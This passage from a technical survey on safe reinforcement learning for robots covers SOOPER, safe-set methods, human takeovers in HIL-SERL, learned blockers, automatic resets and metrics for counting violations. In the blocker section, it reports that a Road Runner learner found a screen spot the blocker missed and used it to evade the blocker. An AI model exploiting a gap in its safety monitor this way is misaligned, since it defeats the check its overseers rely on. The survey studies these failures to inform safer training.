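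SafeOpt suits the connector arm if the engineer wants to tune two or three settings, such as stiffness and approach speed, but not a neural network with thousands of weights. With ten candidate values per setting, three settings give 1,000 combinations and ten give 10 billion. *Efficient sample selection for safe learning* (2022) avoids a fixed grid by solving a series of optimisation problems to find the next combination to try. Wendl and colleagues still describe this family of methods as limited to a few parameters.

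Small safe steps can also miss the best setting. Suppose the arm vibrates dangerously between 1.7 and 2.2 cm/s but works well at 2.5. SafeOpt will stop below 1.7, because every path of small increases passes through the dangerous range. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) makes the same limitation explicit for whole policies. Its proof compares the final policy only with safe policies connected to the starting policy by a continuous path of safe policies.

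### Making sure the robot can return

SafeOpt treats each trial as independent, but a moving robot starts each action in the state left by the last one. The connector arm might push a plug halfway into a socket with only 8 newtons of force, but then a latch catches and pulling the plug out takes 25 newtons. The force stayed within the limit on the way in, yet the arm can no longer withdraw safely. In 2012, Moldovan and Abbeel proposed that a robot should explore only states from which it can still return.

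In *Safe Stochastic Explorer*, Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) divide this requirement into three conditions. The state must be within the safety limit. The robot must be able to return from it to its starting region without leaving that limit. It must also be able to reach the state by passing only through states that meet both of these conditions. If a nudge might move the plug by 1 mm or 2 mm, the arm needs a safe way back from both positions.

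In 2017, Berkenkamp and colleagues extended safe expansion to dynamical systems with continuous states. They used a Lyapunov function, a quantity such as energy that decreases at every step under a stable controller. Suppose a swinging arm has an energy of 3, and the model predicts that the next value will be between 2.2 and 2.8. The energy then falls even in the worst case, whereas a prediction of 2.2 to 3.3 would allow it to rise. If the energy is certain to fall throughout the region where it is at most 3, the arm cannot leave that region.

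Wendl and colleagues point out that this method needs a manual reset at every time step and a grid over the state space. An arm with six joints has six positions and six speeds, so ten grid values for each would give a trillion cells.

### SOOPER

SOOPER, which Wendl and colleagues published in January 2026, replaces the grid with neural networks and a backup policy. The backup policy comes from a simulator or recordings and is slow but conservative. An ensemble of networks trained on the same data predicts the next state, reward and cost. As in MOPO, disagreement between the networks indicates uncertainty.

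#### The switching rule

Before each action, the software checks whether

cost so far + pessimistic future cost < budget

The future cost is the cost the model predicts if the robot takes the proposed action once and then follows the backup policy for the rest of the trial. The software adds a penalty for disagreement at every predicted step, which makes the estimate pessimistic.

Suppose the budget is 10, the arm has already accumulated a cost of 6, and future costs are not discounted. If the pessimistic estimate of a push's future cost is 3, the total is 9 and the arm may make the push. If the estimate is 5, the total is 11 and the backup policy takes over.

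The rule works because, before the robot commits to an action, it checks that switching to the backup policy afterwards should still keep the total cost within the budget. If the arm makes the push with a future cost of 3, the software has already checked that the total should stay below 10 after such a switch. There is no earlier check at the first step, so the method has to assume that the backup policy can complete the whole trial within the budget. In the proof, once the backup policy takes over, it keeps control until the trial ends, whereas in Recovery RL the task policy can regain control as soon as the estimated risk falls.

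More actions are permitted as disagreement falls. Suppose the blocked push has a predicted cost of 2 and an uncertainty penalty of 3. If more data reduce the penalty to 1, the pessimistic cost drops from 5 to 3 and the arm may make the push. Some of these data can come from trials where the arm has used less of its budget. If its cost so far is only 4, the push brings the pessimistic total to 9 and is allowed even before the penalty falls.

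#### Exploring inside the learned model

The new policy does most of its practice inside the learned model, where a violation damages nothing. If the switching rule would call the backup policy, the simulated trial ends, and the new policy receives a low estimate of the reward the backup policy would have earned from there. If that estimate is 4 and a different route earns 7 without triggering the switch, the new policy learns to prefer the different route.

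Ending imagined trials early trains the policy to rely less on its backup. Wendl and colleagues compared SOOPER with a version that let imagined trials continue, using a simulated cart with a pole and a simulated race car. SOOPER's costs fell during training, and it called the backup policy less often. The other version's costs stayed high because the policy got no signal that its actions would trigger the backup.

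The policy also receives an exploration bonus in the model:

reward + weight × disagreement

Suppose a familiar route has a reward of 5 and a disagreement of 0.2, and an unfamiliar route has a reward of 4.5 and a disagreement of 1. With a weight of 1 on disagreement, the totals are 5.2 and 5.5, so the policy tries the unfamiliar route. Once trials reduce that route's disagreement to 0.3, its total falls to 4.8 and the policy returns to the familiar route. Disagreement makes an action more attractive during planning, although it also makes the action harder to approve on the robot.

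The weight on the bonus needs tuning. In the cart-and-pole task, a small bonus left the safe region too small, while a large one made the policy spend too much time exploring.

ActSafe, a 2025 method from an overlapping group of researchers, separates these goals. It first explores within the safe set to improve its model, ignoring the task reward, so its performance during this phase can be arbitrarily poor. It then uses the model to find a good policy. SOOPER pursues the task from the beginning, and Wendl and colleagues prove a bound on its total shortfall from the best safe policy over N episodes. The bound is proportional to Γ^(7/2) · √N, where Γ measures how much the robot can still learn about the dynamics. Γ also grows with N, so the bound guarantees that the average shortfall shrinks to zero only if Γ grows more slowly than about the seventh root of N.

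#### Simulated comparisons

Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks, including a walking humanoid with limits on its joint positions and a race car that had to avoid obstacles. They trained each backup policy in a simulator with dynamics that differed from those in the test. For the race car, the training simulator left out the interaction between the tyres and the ground.

The experiments compared SOOPER with SAILR, which also uses a backup policy, and with two general solvers for constrained problems, CRPO and a Lagrangian method. All four methods started from the same policy, and each experiment used five random seeds. SOOPER kept its measured cost within the limit throughout training on all five tasks. On each task, it performed at least as well as the other methods that stayed within the limit. The team estimated each cost by averaging over 128 trials, so individual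 trials may have exceeded the limit.

Another experiment separated the backup policy's role in keeping the robot safe from its role in showing the robot how to do the task. The team halved the target size in a navigation task and gave some learners a simple backup that only braked. When the main policy started from the earlier navigation policy, the braking backup kept the cost within the limit, but learning was slower than with SOOPER. Policies that started from scratch did not solve the task within 200 episodes, even with SOOPER's backup policy. A good starting policy therefore matters for learning speed as well as safety.

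SOOPER also stayed within the limits when the team added random disturbances of up to 0.25 to actions that range from −1 to 1. This is useful evidence because the proof assumes a simpler kind of noise.

#### Starting from recordings

For one Safety Gym navigation task, the team trained the backup policy on 2 million recorded transitions, using MOPO and a Lagrangian method to keep within the budget. SOOPER then improved this policy online, outperforming the competing methods while staying within the budget. At ten actions a second, the connector arm would need about 56 hours to record that much data.

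The team needed far less data on a real race car, where 25,000 transitions, or roughly ten minutes of driving, were enough to train a backup policy that SOOPER could improve without exceeding the budget. However, a policy trained in a simulator drove the car to collect this data, so the experiment still depended on a simulator.

#### The race car

In the main hardware experiment, a small remote-controlled car had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The software sent it commands 60 times a second, and both the motors and the motion-capture system that tracked the car had delays. The backup policy came from a simulator based on the car's physics, and SOOPER then learned on the real car. The team repeated the experiment with five random seeds. After training, SOOPER's reward was about twice the backup policy's, and the measured cost stayed within the limit throughout.

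The car may still have hit tyres while achieving that result. The cost of a collision is the car's kinetic energy, so a gentle touch adds very little, and hitting a tyre at 2 m/s adds four times as much as hitting it at 1 m/s. Leaving the arena adds a fixed cost. The budget therefore limits the average severity of these events, which is reasonable for a small car and tyres but would be a poor limit for a robot near people.

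The experiment is still stronger evidence than a test of a finished policy, because the learning happened on the robot and the team tracked cost throughout. The team compared SOOPER only with its starting policy, not with rival methods, so the comparisons between methods come from simulation.

### When the guarantee holds

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SOOPER keeps its expected discounted cost within the budget in every training episode. As with any limit on expected cost, a single episode can still go far over the budget. Suppose the arm has accumulated a cost of 6, and the backup policy's future cost is 0 in nine cases out of ten and 30 in the tenth. The expected total is 9, so the rule allows the action, but one episode in ten ends with a total of 36. Wendl and colleagues leave limits on particular states, which would rule out more of these cases, to future work.

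The proof also assumes that the model's uncertainty is calibrated, meaning that, with high probability, the true dynamics lie within the model's predicted range for every state and action. As with MOPO's models, networks trained only on clean sockets may make similar predictions about a dirty one and still be wrong. The engineer can check how often new measurements fall within the predicted range, but only in situations the arm has already visited, whereas the proof also requires the range to be right in those it has not.

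The theory and the practical algorithm differ here. The proof sets the weight on disagreement to

C · γ/(1 − γ) · (1 + √n) · β / σ

where n is the number of state variables, σ is the size of the random noise, β sets the width of the uncertainty range and C is a bound that depends on the largest possible cost. With C = 1, γ = 0.99, n = 6, β = 2 and σ = 0.01, the weight is about 68,000. A disagreement of just 0.0001 would then add almost 7 to the predicted cost at a single step, which is most of a budget of 10. A robot with this weight would hardly explore. In their experiments, the team varied the weight as an ordinary setting. On the cart and pole, a higher weight made the robot respect the limit more consistently, while a lower one improved performance. The experiments therefore support a practical version of the rule, and the proof covers a much more cautious one.

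Another assumption is that the dynamics, reward and cost change smoothly, with known limits on how fast. This is plausible for a car on a flat floor, but less so when a robot touches something. When a pin meets the edge of its socket, the force can jump within a fraction of a millimetre. An engineer can allow for the jump by assuming a very high maximum rate of change, but then only tiny steps are permitted. In the SafeOpt example, raising the assumed maximum rate from 10 to 100 would reduce the first speed increase from 0.3 to 0.03 cm/s.

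The backup policy must also be safe before learning begins, under every model consistent with the initial data. If the policy comes from a simulator, the engineer has to know how far the simulator can differ from reality. Wendl and colleagues tried backup policies with three levels of caution. All three worked, but the researchers had trained each one to be cautious enough for its simulator gap, so these tests do not show what happens when a backup policy is less safe than the engineer believes.

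Finally, the method divides learning into episodes and resets the robot after each one. The backup policy has to be safe from the starting states, so each reset must restore the conditions the engineer assumed. If a trial bends a pin slightly and no one notices, the next trial starts with a damaged connector, which the same gentle push may break. Wendl and colleagues describe learning without resets as an open problem.

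### Three other methods from 2026

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* and *Safe Stochastic Explorer* also expand a safe set. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (Lim, Jeong and Lee, 2026) instead keeps all data collection inside a fixed safe set. The table compares their main assumptions and hardware tests with those of SOOPER.

| Method | What must be true at the start | Test on a real robot |
|---|---|---|
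| SOOPER | The backup policy meets the budget and the model's uncertainty is calibrated | Race car, five runs |
| Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning | At least one policy meets the budget, with some margin, under every plausible model | Race car, three runs |
| Safe Stochastic Explorer | The robot starts in a safe region, and the engineer knows how uncertain its movements are | Franka arm, two arrangements of objects |
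| Safe-support Q-learning | A varied policy never leaves the safe set | None |

#### Sampling whole models

Vignola and colleagues replace the penalty for disagreement with a set of complete models, each a plausible version of the robot's dynamics. A new policy's predicted cost must stay within the budget minus a small margin in every model. Suppose the budget is 10, the margin is 1, and five models predict costs of 6, 7, 7.5, 8 and 9.5. The average is 7.6, but the method rejects the policy because 9.5 is above the limit of 9.

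The guarantee requires at least one sampled model to be close to the real robot, which can take a very large number of samples. With moderate values for the other quantities in the paper's formula, 95% confidence requires about 66,000 models for four state variables and about 1.5 billion for eight. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the number can be large but report that far fewer models were enough in practice.

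To encourage exploration, the method requires each trial to visit states whose total uncertainty is above a threshold, rather than adding a bonus to the reward. If the policy that looks best already does this, it can run unchanged. If no safe policy can reach the threshold, exploration stops, because the remaining uncertainty is small.

In two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up and balancing a pole on a cart, the method respected the limit in every episode and came close to the best possible performance. A version that checked only the average model violated the limit in both tasks. On the pendulum, the method also found a good policy faster than ActSafe, which spent its first three or five episodes only exploring.

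For the real race car, the team replaced Gaussian processes with an ensemble of neural networks, which they first trained on recordings from the car. In three runs, the method improved on the starting policy and kept the cost within the limit. A version that used only the average cost estimate had higher costs during training. The proof covers Gaussian processes, so it does not apply directly to this experiment. Several researchers worked on both this method and SOOPER, and both teams used a small race car, so the two results are not fully independent.

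#### Pushing unknown objects

Shinde and colleagues deal with uncertain movements, such as a rover skidding on sand or a bottle sliding when an arm pushes it. Their method uses a Gaussian process to learn a map of danger and accounts for the possible results of each movement. They compared it in simulation with an earlier method that expands a safe set but ignores randomness in movement.

| Simulated task | Trials | Earlier method: success | Earlier method: violations | New method: success | New method: violations |
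|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving on a grid | 80 | 35% | 65% | 100% | 0% |
| Moving between continuous positions | 425 | 42% | 50% | 70% | 7% |
| Pushing past objects without tipping them | 55 | 36% | 51% | 82% | 4% |

The grid result comes from the version with the strongest theory, which checks that the robot can return. Zero violations in 80 trials is still compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 4%, at 95% confidence. The other two versions drop the return requirement, so the robot can get stuck. In the continuous task, the planner also received a nearly exact value for the movement noise, which an engineer would have to estimate on a real robot.

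The object-pushing version gradually lowers its safety margin when it cannot find a way forward. The margin is a multiple of the model's uncertainty and can fall to 1.45 standard deviations. If the model's errors follow a normal distribution, a state that just passes at that level has about a 7% chance of being unsafe. Raising the assumed movement noise eliminated all violations in the 55 trials but lowered the success rate from 82% to 76%.

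In a hardware test, a Franka arm used a spatula to push between cans that looked alike but had different weights and centres of mass. It reached the other side without tipping any can too far, in both an easy and a hard arrangement. The comparison method went straight to the goal and knocked cans over. Unlike the race-car experiments, this test demonstrates safe contact with unknown objects, but it includes no violation rate from repeated trials.

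#### Learning without leaving the safe set

Safe-support Q-learning collects all its data with a policy that the engineer already trusts. This policy need not be good at the task, but its actions must vary enough to show which ones work better. The algorithm then favours the better actions in proportion to

share of the trusted policy's actions × e^(Q/λ)

where λ controls how far the new policy can move from the trusted one. With λ = 1, this gives the same shift as implicit Q-learning did for the two pushes, raising the share of harder ones from 20% to about 40%. A twist that the trusted policy never makes stays at zero, apart from a small adjustment that keeps the formula well defined.

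If the trusted policy never leaves the safe set, a new policy that only changes how often it takes the same actions cannot leave it either. This guarantee fails if the trusted policy is safe only most of the time, because the new policy may learn to favour a damaging push that seats the connector faster.

Lim and colleagues describe the assumption of a perfectly safe policy as primarily conceptual, and in practice they allow a small chance of unsafe states. They tested the method in simulation on a simple grid game and on balancing a pole on a cart. It learned well in most settings but performed poorly on the cart when it had to learn a continuous trusted policy from recordings. That setting is the closest to the connector arm, because an engineer would probably have an operator's recordings and need the arm to learn continuous movements.

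## Human intervention and resetting between trials

A person supervising a robot during training has up to four jobs. Before practice begins, they steer the arm through demonstrations. During a trial, they watch and take over if damage looks likely. Afterwards, they record whether the trial succeeded and restore the scene. For the connector arm, this means checking for the click, looking for bent pins, pulling the connector out and putting it back in the gripper. Software can do part of this work, but it needs a reliable way to recognise success, danger and a properly restored scene.

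### How fast a person can react

If the arm moves at 0.25 m/s and the supervisor takes 0.4 seconds to notice a problem and respond, the arm travels 10 cm before the response takes effect. The connector is usually less than 10 cm from the socket when an insertion goes wrong, so at this speed the supervisor can't prevent the collision.

If the supervisor starts to react only when the connector touches the socket in the wrong place, the force can build up before they intervene. At a spring stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre, it reaches 20 newtons when the controller's target is 2 cm past the point of contact. To keep the force below 20 newtons during a 0.4-second reaction time, the target must move at less than 5 cm/s, and this calculation leaves out the impact. The fast controller therefore has to limit the force. A supervisor is more useful for problems that take a second or more to develop,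 such as a connector slowly tilting in the gripper.

### How corrections enter the training data

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science Robotics* in 2025) introduced HIL-SERL, which adds live human corrections to SERL. The supervisor can take control with a 3D mouse at any step and hand it back later in the same trial.

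The software keeps two stores of data. One starts with 20 to 30 demonstrations, and the other collects all the data from practice. Corrections go into both stores, while the policy's own actions go only into the second. As in RLPD, each store supplies half of every training batch.

Suppose the first store holds 2,500 demonstration steps and 500 correction steps, and the second holds 10,000 practice steps, including the same 500 corrections. A batch of 256 steps, half from each store, then contains about 28 corrections. If the corrections were only in the second store, it would contain about six. The policy therefore learns quickly from the moments when it needed help. It does not have to copy the supervisor, because the algorithm still learns from reward and can drop a clumsy correction once it finds a better action.

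#### How a policy comes to rely on takeovers

A supervisor's corrections can cause the critic to overvalue the states that the policy's mistakes lead to. Suppose the policy tilts the connector, and the supervisor takes over and seats it ten steps later. With a reward of 1 for seating the connector and a discount factor of 0.99, the tilted position appears to be worth about 0.9. If the policy alone would recover from the tilt in only 20% of trials, the position's value under the policy is at most 0.2. The higher value is correct for the supervisor's actions, but the critic can extend it to the policy's actions, and training then does little to discourage tilting the connector.

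Luo and colleagues advise against repeated long takeovers that end in success, especially early in training, because such takeovers lead the critic to overestimate values and make training unstable. In their experience, the policy improved faster when the supervisor made short, specific corrections and otherwise let the robot explore. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes another remedy, used in a system called TORL-VLA, in which the critic does not credit the policy's actions before a takeover with a success that came after it.

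The takeover can also be used to teach the robot what to avoid. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), a method called RLIF gives the policy a negative reward when a person steps in. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) trains a network to estimate the probability of a takeover and uses the estimate as a risk signal. Both signals depend on the supervisor's judgement, so a nervous supervisor who interrupts harmless pushes will teach the arm to avoid them.

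Too much help also deprives the policy of practice at finishing alone. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, saw signs of this in a drawer-opening task where software made the corrections. When the corrections never stopped, performance peaked after about 19,500 steps and then declined. Performance was better when the software stopped making corrections once the policy could do the task.

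### HIL-SERL's results

Before training the policy, the HIL-SERL team steered the robot for about five minutes per task to collect roughly 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure. The team used these to train a classifier that used camera images to decide when to reward the policy, so nobody had to label each trial. The classifier was usually more than 95% accurate, and the team collected extra examples where it made mistakes.

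For tasks involving contact, the policy sent its targets to SERL's clamped impedance controller. Two fast tasks, whipping a block out of a Jenga tower and flipping an object in a pan, used direct force commands instead.

The team trained 12 policies, and each one succeeded in all 100 test trials. Training took 1 to 2.5 hours per policy, except for the policy for fitting a timing belt, which took 6 hours. The table compares some of these policies with imitation learning.

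| Task | Training time | Imitation: success | HIL-SERL: success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a memory card | 1.5 hours | 29% | 100% |
| Pick up and insert a USB connector | 2.5 hours | 26% | 100% |
| Press a cable into a clip | 1.25 hours | 95% | 100% |
| Fit a car dashboard panel with two arms | 2 hours | 41% | 100% |
| Fit a timing belt with two arms | 6 hours | 2% | 100% |
| Whip out a Jenga block | 1.25 hours | 8% | 100% |

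For 10 of the 12 policies, the baseline was HG-DAgger, which imitates both demonstrations and corrections. It had the same number of practice episodes as HIL-SERL and a similar number of corrections per episode, and its average success rate on these ten tasks was 54%. Because the two methods received about the same amount of human help, the difference in success rate comes mainly from how they used it. HIL-SERL was also faster across all the tasks, at 5.4 seconds per attempt compared with 9.6 for imitation.

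Live corrections were impractical in the two fast tasks, so HIL-SERL learned from demonstrations and its own practice, and the comparison policies imitated 50 or 200 demonstrations.

In another test, the robot trained with 200 demonstrations but no live corrections. Its success rate was 48% on the memory card, 0% on the dashboard panel, and 100% on flipping the object. With neither demonstrations nor corrections, it failed at all three tasks. For a contact task like connector insertion, a few well-timed corrections may therefore help more than many extra demonstrations.

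#### Fewer interventions over time

At first, the supervisors took over often and for long stretches. Later, short corrections were enough, and the share of steps under human control eventually fell to 0% in the tasks Luo and colleagues plotted. With HG-DAgger, this share did not fall consistently.

This decline occurred partly because the supervisors deliberately helped less as the policy improved. The 100 test trials per task are better evidence that the policies could work alone. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* recommends recording the purposes of an intervention separately, because a single takeover can be a safety measure, training data and evidence about the robot's autonomy.

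The main results include no count of collisions or excessive forces. Luo and colleagues say that training did not damage the delicate computer parts, and that the computer started after the robot assembled them. This is encouraging for the connector arm, but it does not show how often a supervisor prevented damage. The results also depend on enough practice, as HIL-SERL's 32% success rate in the ConRFT comparison shows.

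### Training a blocker to replace the supervisor

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried to automate the human supervisor's job of preventing unsafe actions. They tested this on three Atari games, in which they defined certain events as catastrophic, such as losing a life on the first level of *Road Runner*. For about 4.5 hours, a person watched every frame of a slowed-down game, replaced each catastrophic action with a safe one, and gave the learner a penalty. A neural network called the blocker then learned to imitate these decisions and replaced the person for 12 to 24 hours, with the game running at full speed.

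In *Pong* and *Space Invaders*, the blocker prevented every catastrophe, while a learner without supervision caused more than 10,000 in each game. A third learner was penalized for catastrophic actions but not blocked from taking them, and it never stopped causing catastrophes. In *Pong*, this was because it forgot what it had learned. Even after the blocked learner had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 0.3, so the blocker had to stay on permanently.

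#### Where the blocker failed

In *Road Runner*, the learner could score more points by dying at the right moment and repeating the first level than by playing the second, so it had an incentive to get past the blocker. An early blocker stopped the usual way of dying, but after 16 million frames the learner found that it could wait in the top right corner of the screen to be killed. The blocker did not detect the danger there, and the death rate rose almost to the level without supervision.

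Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting errors in the 20,000 training labels, then retrained the blocker. This cut the death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 without supervision. A robot's policy could find similar gaps in its blocker if a damaging push seats connectors faster, so the engineer should keep checking the blocker even when it has worked well.

#### The cost of labelling rare dangers

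The time a person needs to train a blocker is

time = seconds per label × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

For *Pong*, the labelling time was 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. The learner attempted catastrophic actions often, so examples were easy to collect. Once it had learned to avoid them, only about one observation in 100,000 was catastrophic. Starting with a learner that careful would have raised the labelling time to about 110 days.

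The same problem would affect a connector arm that already has a good offline policy. If the arm makes a dangerous push once in 1,000 trials, someone would have to watch 120,000 trials to collect 120 examples of dangerous pushes. At 10 seconds per trial, that is about 333 hours of constant watching. Saunders and colleagues suggest seeking out catastrophes early, and on real hardware the engineer could do this with scrap connectors.

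Dangers that build up slowly are even harder to handle. The study included only catastrophes that a person could avert at the last moment. When a latch weakens over hundreds of insertions, there is no single action to block, so the engineer needs inspections and a limit on total use.

### Returning to the start

A reset can itself cause damage, since a scripted withdrawal may bend the pins of a tilted connector. A person can see the angle and adjust the withdrawal, but then has to do so after every trial. Task design can make resets easier. In the memory card task, Luo and colleagues defined success as full insertion without closing the lock, so that the card would come out easily.

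Eysenbach and colleagues reward the second policy, called the reset policy, for returning the robot to its starting state. The robot takes an action from the task policy only if the reset policy's critic scores that action above a threshold. If the reset reward is 1 at the start and 0 elsewhere, this score estimates the probability of getting back. With a threshold of 0.8, the robot would push a straight connector 1 mm deeper if the estimated chance of return were 0.95. If the connector were tilted and the chance were only 0.3, the reset policy would take over and withdraw it.

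To guard against errors in any one critic, the method normally trained 20 critics and ended the attempt if any gave an estimate below the threshold. In simulation, a robot learned to push a puck to a goal with half as many manual resets as standard training. A simulated two-legged runner on a cliff needed about a tenth as many resets and earned more reward because it spent less time stuck at the bottom.

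The software calls a person only after the reset policy has failed a set number of times. On the puck task, allowing one attempt cut manual resets by 64%. Allowing four attempts reduced them by a further factor of 2.5 but lowered the reward by up to a quarter. On the connector arm, repeated attempts to free a jammed plug may do more damage than calling a person after the first failed attempt.

The method also taught a robot to insert a peg by treating removal as the task and insertion as the reset. Training began with the peg in the hole. As the reset policy improved, the critics let the robot pull the peg farther away, so the insertions gradually became harder. A learner that always started with the peg outside the hole never learned to insert it.

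All these tests were in simulation, where software can tell exactly whether the robot is back at the start. A real robot has to judge this from noisy sensors. Eysenbach and colleagues also counted every manual reset equally, although picking up a dropped block is far less trouble than replacing a broken glass.

On real hardware, some tasks can reset one another. *Practice Is Not Free* (2026) cites a robot hand that trained this way for more than 60 hours without human resets, but points out that such practice still uses robot time, wears out parts and needs human attention.

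### Attempts to reduce supervision in 2026

#### Rules based on one demonstration

AutoSERL, the method of Liu and colleagues, bases its corrections on a single recorded trial. When the gripper strays more than 2 cm from the current part of the recorded path, the software guides it back to within 5 mm. Another rule prevents the software from pulling the gripper back to a part of the path it has already passed.

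If the gripper makes less than 5 mm of progress in 20 steps near the object, the software treats it as stuck, moves it back to a safe point and replays part of the demonstration. After a trial succeeds with fewer than ten corrections, the software permanently stops making them.

Liu and colleagues tested six tasks, including inserting a plug, hanging up a spoon and opening a drawer. After 8 to 45 minutes of training, each policy succeeded in all 50 final trials without corrections. With the same training time and 20 demonstrations, SERL succeeded in 20 of 50 trials on USB insertion, 6 of 50 on hanging up a correction tape and none on the other four tasks. HIL-SERL also succeeded in all 50 trials on each task. Its training was two minutes shorter on USB insertion, equally long on two tasks and longer on three.

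Every trial in these comparisons began with the objects in the same place, which suits a fixed path. In a separate plug-insertion test, AutoSERL still learned better than SERL when the plug's starting position varied by up to 3 cm, but the corrections remained active throughout training.

The rules respond to position, so they can miss excessive force. An arm that presses too hard while on the recorded path triggers no rule until it counts as stuck. That takes two seconds at ten actions a second, which is long enough to bend a pin. Without the recovery rule, path corrections also sometimes led the robot into positions close to failure, and the system did worse than SERL.

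A person still has to record the demonstration, choose the safe point and the contact point, and label success. Liu and colleagues add that a single recording does not contain enough information for tasks that can fail in many ways.

#### PARTS: practising only the difficult steps

Su, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Pretraining to Proficiency*, reduced the amount of practice that needs supervision. Their method, PARTS, uses residual learning to correct a pretrained policy only in the steps that usually fail. For example, if an arm picks up a connector in 95% of trials, aligns it in 95% and seats it in 40%, the whole task succeeds in about 36% of trials, and more practice at picking up the connector would barely help.

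Coding agents, language models that write software, produce three programs for each difficult step. One determines when the correction policy should act, another checks for success, and the third prepares the next attempt. In a LEGO-sorting task, the correction policy could change only how far the gripper opened. An attempt succeeded if the robot lifted the brick at least 5 cm and held it for a second. The robot then lowered the brick to the table and tried again.

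After 17 minutes of practice, the share of bricks the robot sorted in time rose from 54% to 82%. After 29 minutes, it moved a cable from one router to another in 19 of 20 trials, up from 10. The best rival method succeeded in 14 with the same practice time, but 20 trials are too few to be sure of the difference. The robot's success rate at putting two earbuds in their case quadrupled to about 40%, a figure inferred from the paper's combined results. These practice times exclude resets and pauses for training.

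In the earbud task, easy resets meant that repeated attempts began from nearly the same position, so the policy could learn corrections that worked only there. Su and colleagues countered this by periodically training new networks on all the successful attempts and a sample of the failures, and the success rate fell without this step.

Much of the remaining human work comes before practice. People find the difficult steps, record examples of them, and specify where each attempt starts, what the policy may change and what counts as success. They also review the programs' decisions and choose which retrained policy to use. During earbud practice, a person had to check the success labels because an earbud resting on the case looks like a fully inserted one. A person also had to remove inserted earbuds because the robot could not.

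#### FIND: practising whatever the scene allows

In *Find Something You Can't Do*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) removed most resets by starting each trial from the scene the last one left. Their system, FIND, has eight tasks in four reversible pairs, such as opening and closing a drawer or hanging up a mug and taking it down. A vision-language model identifies the tasks that are possible in the current scene. The software then favours tasks with low recent success rates by weighting each task by 1 minus that rate. If the robot could open the drawer (90% success) or hang up the mug (40%), the weights would be 0.1 and 0.6, so it would practise hanging up the mug about 86% of the time.

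The same model compares images from before and after each trial to determine whether it succeeded. In a test, the version the team chose matched the human labels on all 100 image pairs. Over five training runs, the average success rate across the eight tasks rose from 55% to 71.9% in separate tests judged by people.

In one six-hour run, the robot completed 456 trials, and a person had to restore the scene 30 times. An object had fallen into an awkward position in 21 cases, objects were hard to separate in seven, and an object was out of reach in two. The longest stretch without help was 48 minutes, so someone had to stay nearby. People had also recorded 400 demonstrations and defined the tasks and the conditions for attempting each one.

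The count of 30 includes only events that stopped practice, so it omits cases where the robot pushes too hard but leaves the scene usable. Inserting and withdrawing a connector would be a natural pair of tasks for FIND, but withdrawing the connector does not straighten a bent pin, so the arm would also need a force log and regular inspections.

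## How much learning speed safety costs

With cautious training, the arm may need more hours of practice to learn the connector task, but reckless training may lose those hours to repairs. To choose between them, the engineer has to know how much damage each method causes as well as how long it takes. Researchers measure that damage in several ways, and a method can do well on one measure and poorly on another.

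### Four ways to count violations

A paper may report total violations, violations per trial, violations after training, or successes per violation. The table shows four invented training runs for the connector arm, each the best on one measure. The last column is the ratio of successes to violations, with 1 added to both counts, that Thananjeyan and colleagues used for Recovery RL.

| Training run | Trials | Successes | Violations in total | Violations per 1,000 trials | Violations in 1,000 tests after training | Successes per violation |
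|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped early | 400 | 100 | **2** | 5 | 4 | 34 |
| Rarely touches the socket | 3,000 | 300 | 6 | **2** | 3 | 43 |
| Rough at first | 1,000 | 800 | 40 | 40 | **0** | 20 |
| Long and productive | 4,000 | 3,600 | 12 | 3 | 2 | **277** |

A run may have few violations only because the arm practised very little. The run that stopped early has the fewest violations, but its policy does worst in the tests afterwards.

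Counting violations per trial corrects for the amount of practice, but an arm can score well by avoiding the socket. The rate also depends on trial length. Suppose an untrained walking robot falls in every trial, after 2 seconds on average, and a better one falls in half of its trials, which last 60 seconds on average. The better robot has half as many falls per trial, but only 30 falls per hour compared with 1,800.

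Averages can hide violations entirely. Theoretical papers often define a violation as expected cost minus the budget and add this up over all trials. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024) point out in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* that a trial below the budget then cancels one above it. If the budget is 0.5 and the policies' expected costs alternate between 0 and 1, the sum over 100 trials is zero, although half of the policies exceed the budget. A "hard" count, which adds up only the excesses, gives 25. Costs can also cancel within a trial, as when a gentle approach offsets a violent push. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) avoids this by setting a separate limit on the expected cost of each step.

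Violations after training are the right measure for a policy that learned in a simulator. For a policy that learned on a real arm, this measure omits the 40 violations that occurred during training in the rough run, before it reached its perfect score.

The ratio of successes to violations, with one added to each count, rises with each success. But an arm that never moves scores 1, which is higher than the 0.84 scored by an arm that seats 50 connectors and causes 60 violations. The ratio also improves when the engineer simply keeps a good policy running. If a run with 40 violations and a ratio of 20 continued until the arm had seated another 8,000 connectors without a violation, its ratio would rise to 215.

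In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei recommend reporting the final policy's task performance and cost together with the average cost over all of training. They want this average to cover everything the robot did while learning, not a separate set of test runs. Multiplying it by the number of training steps gives the total cost.

### A bound on the probability of failure

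Bharadhwaj and colleagues proved that, with high probability, each policy update in their conservative safety critic method satisfies

failure probability ≤ χ + sampling error − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) · γ · ε/(1 − γ)²

χ is the chosen limit. The sampling error arises because the algorithm estimates the current failure rate from a finite number of trials, and it shrinks with more trials. Δ is the average amount by which the critic overestimates danger. The last term is the overshoot from the bound for constrained policy optimization, where δ is the largest policy change allowed in one update. Here ε, the maximum advantage, measures changes in expected future failures.

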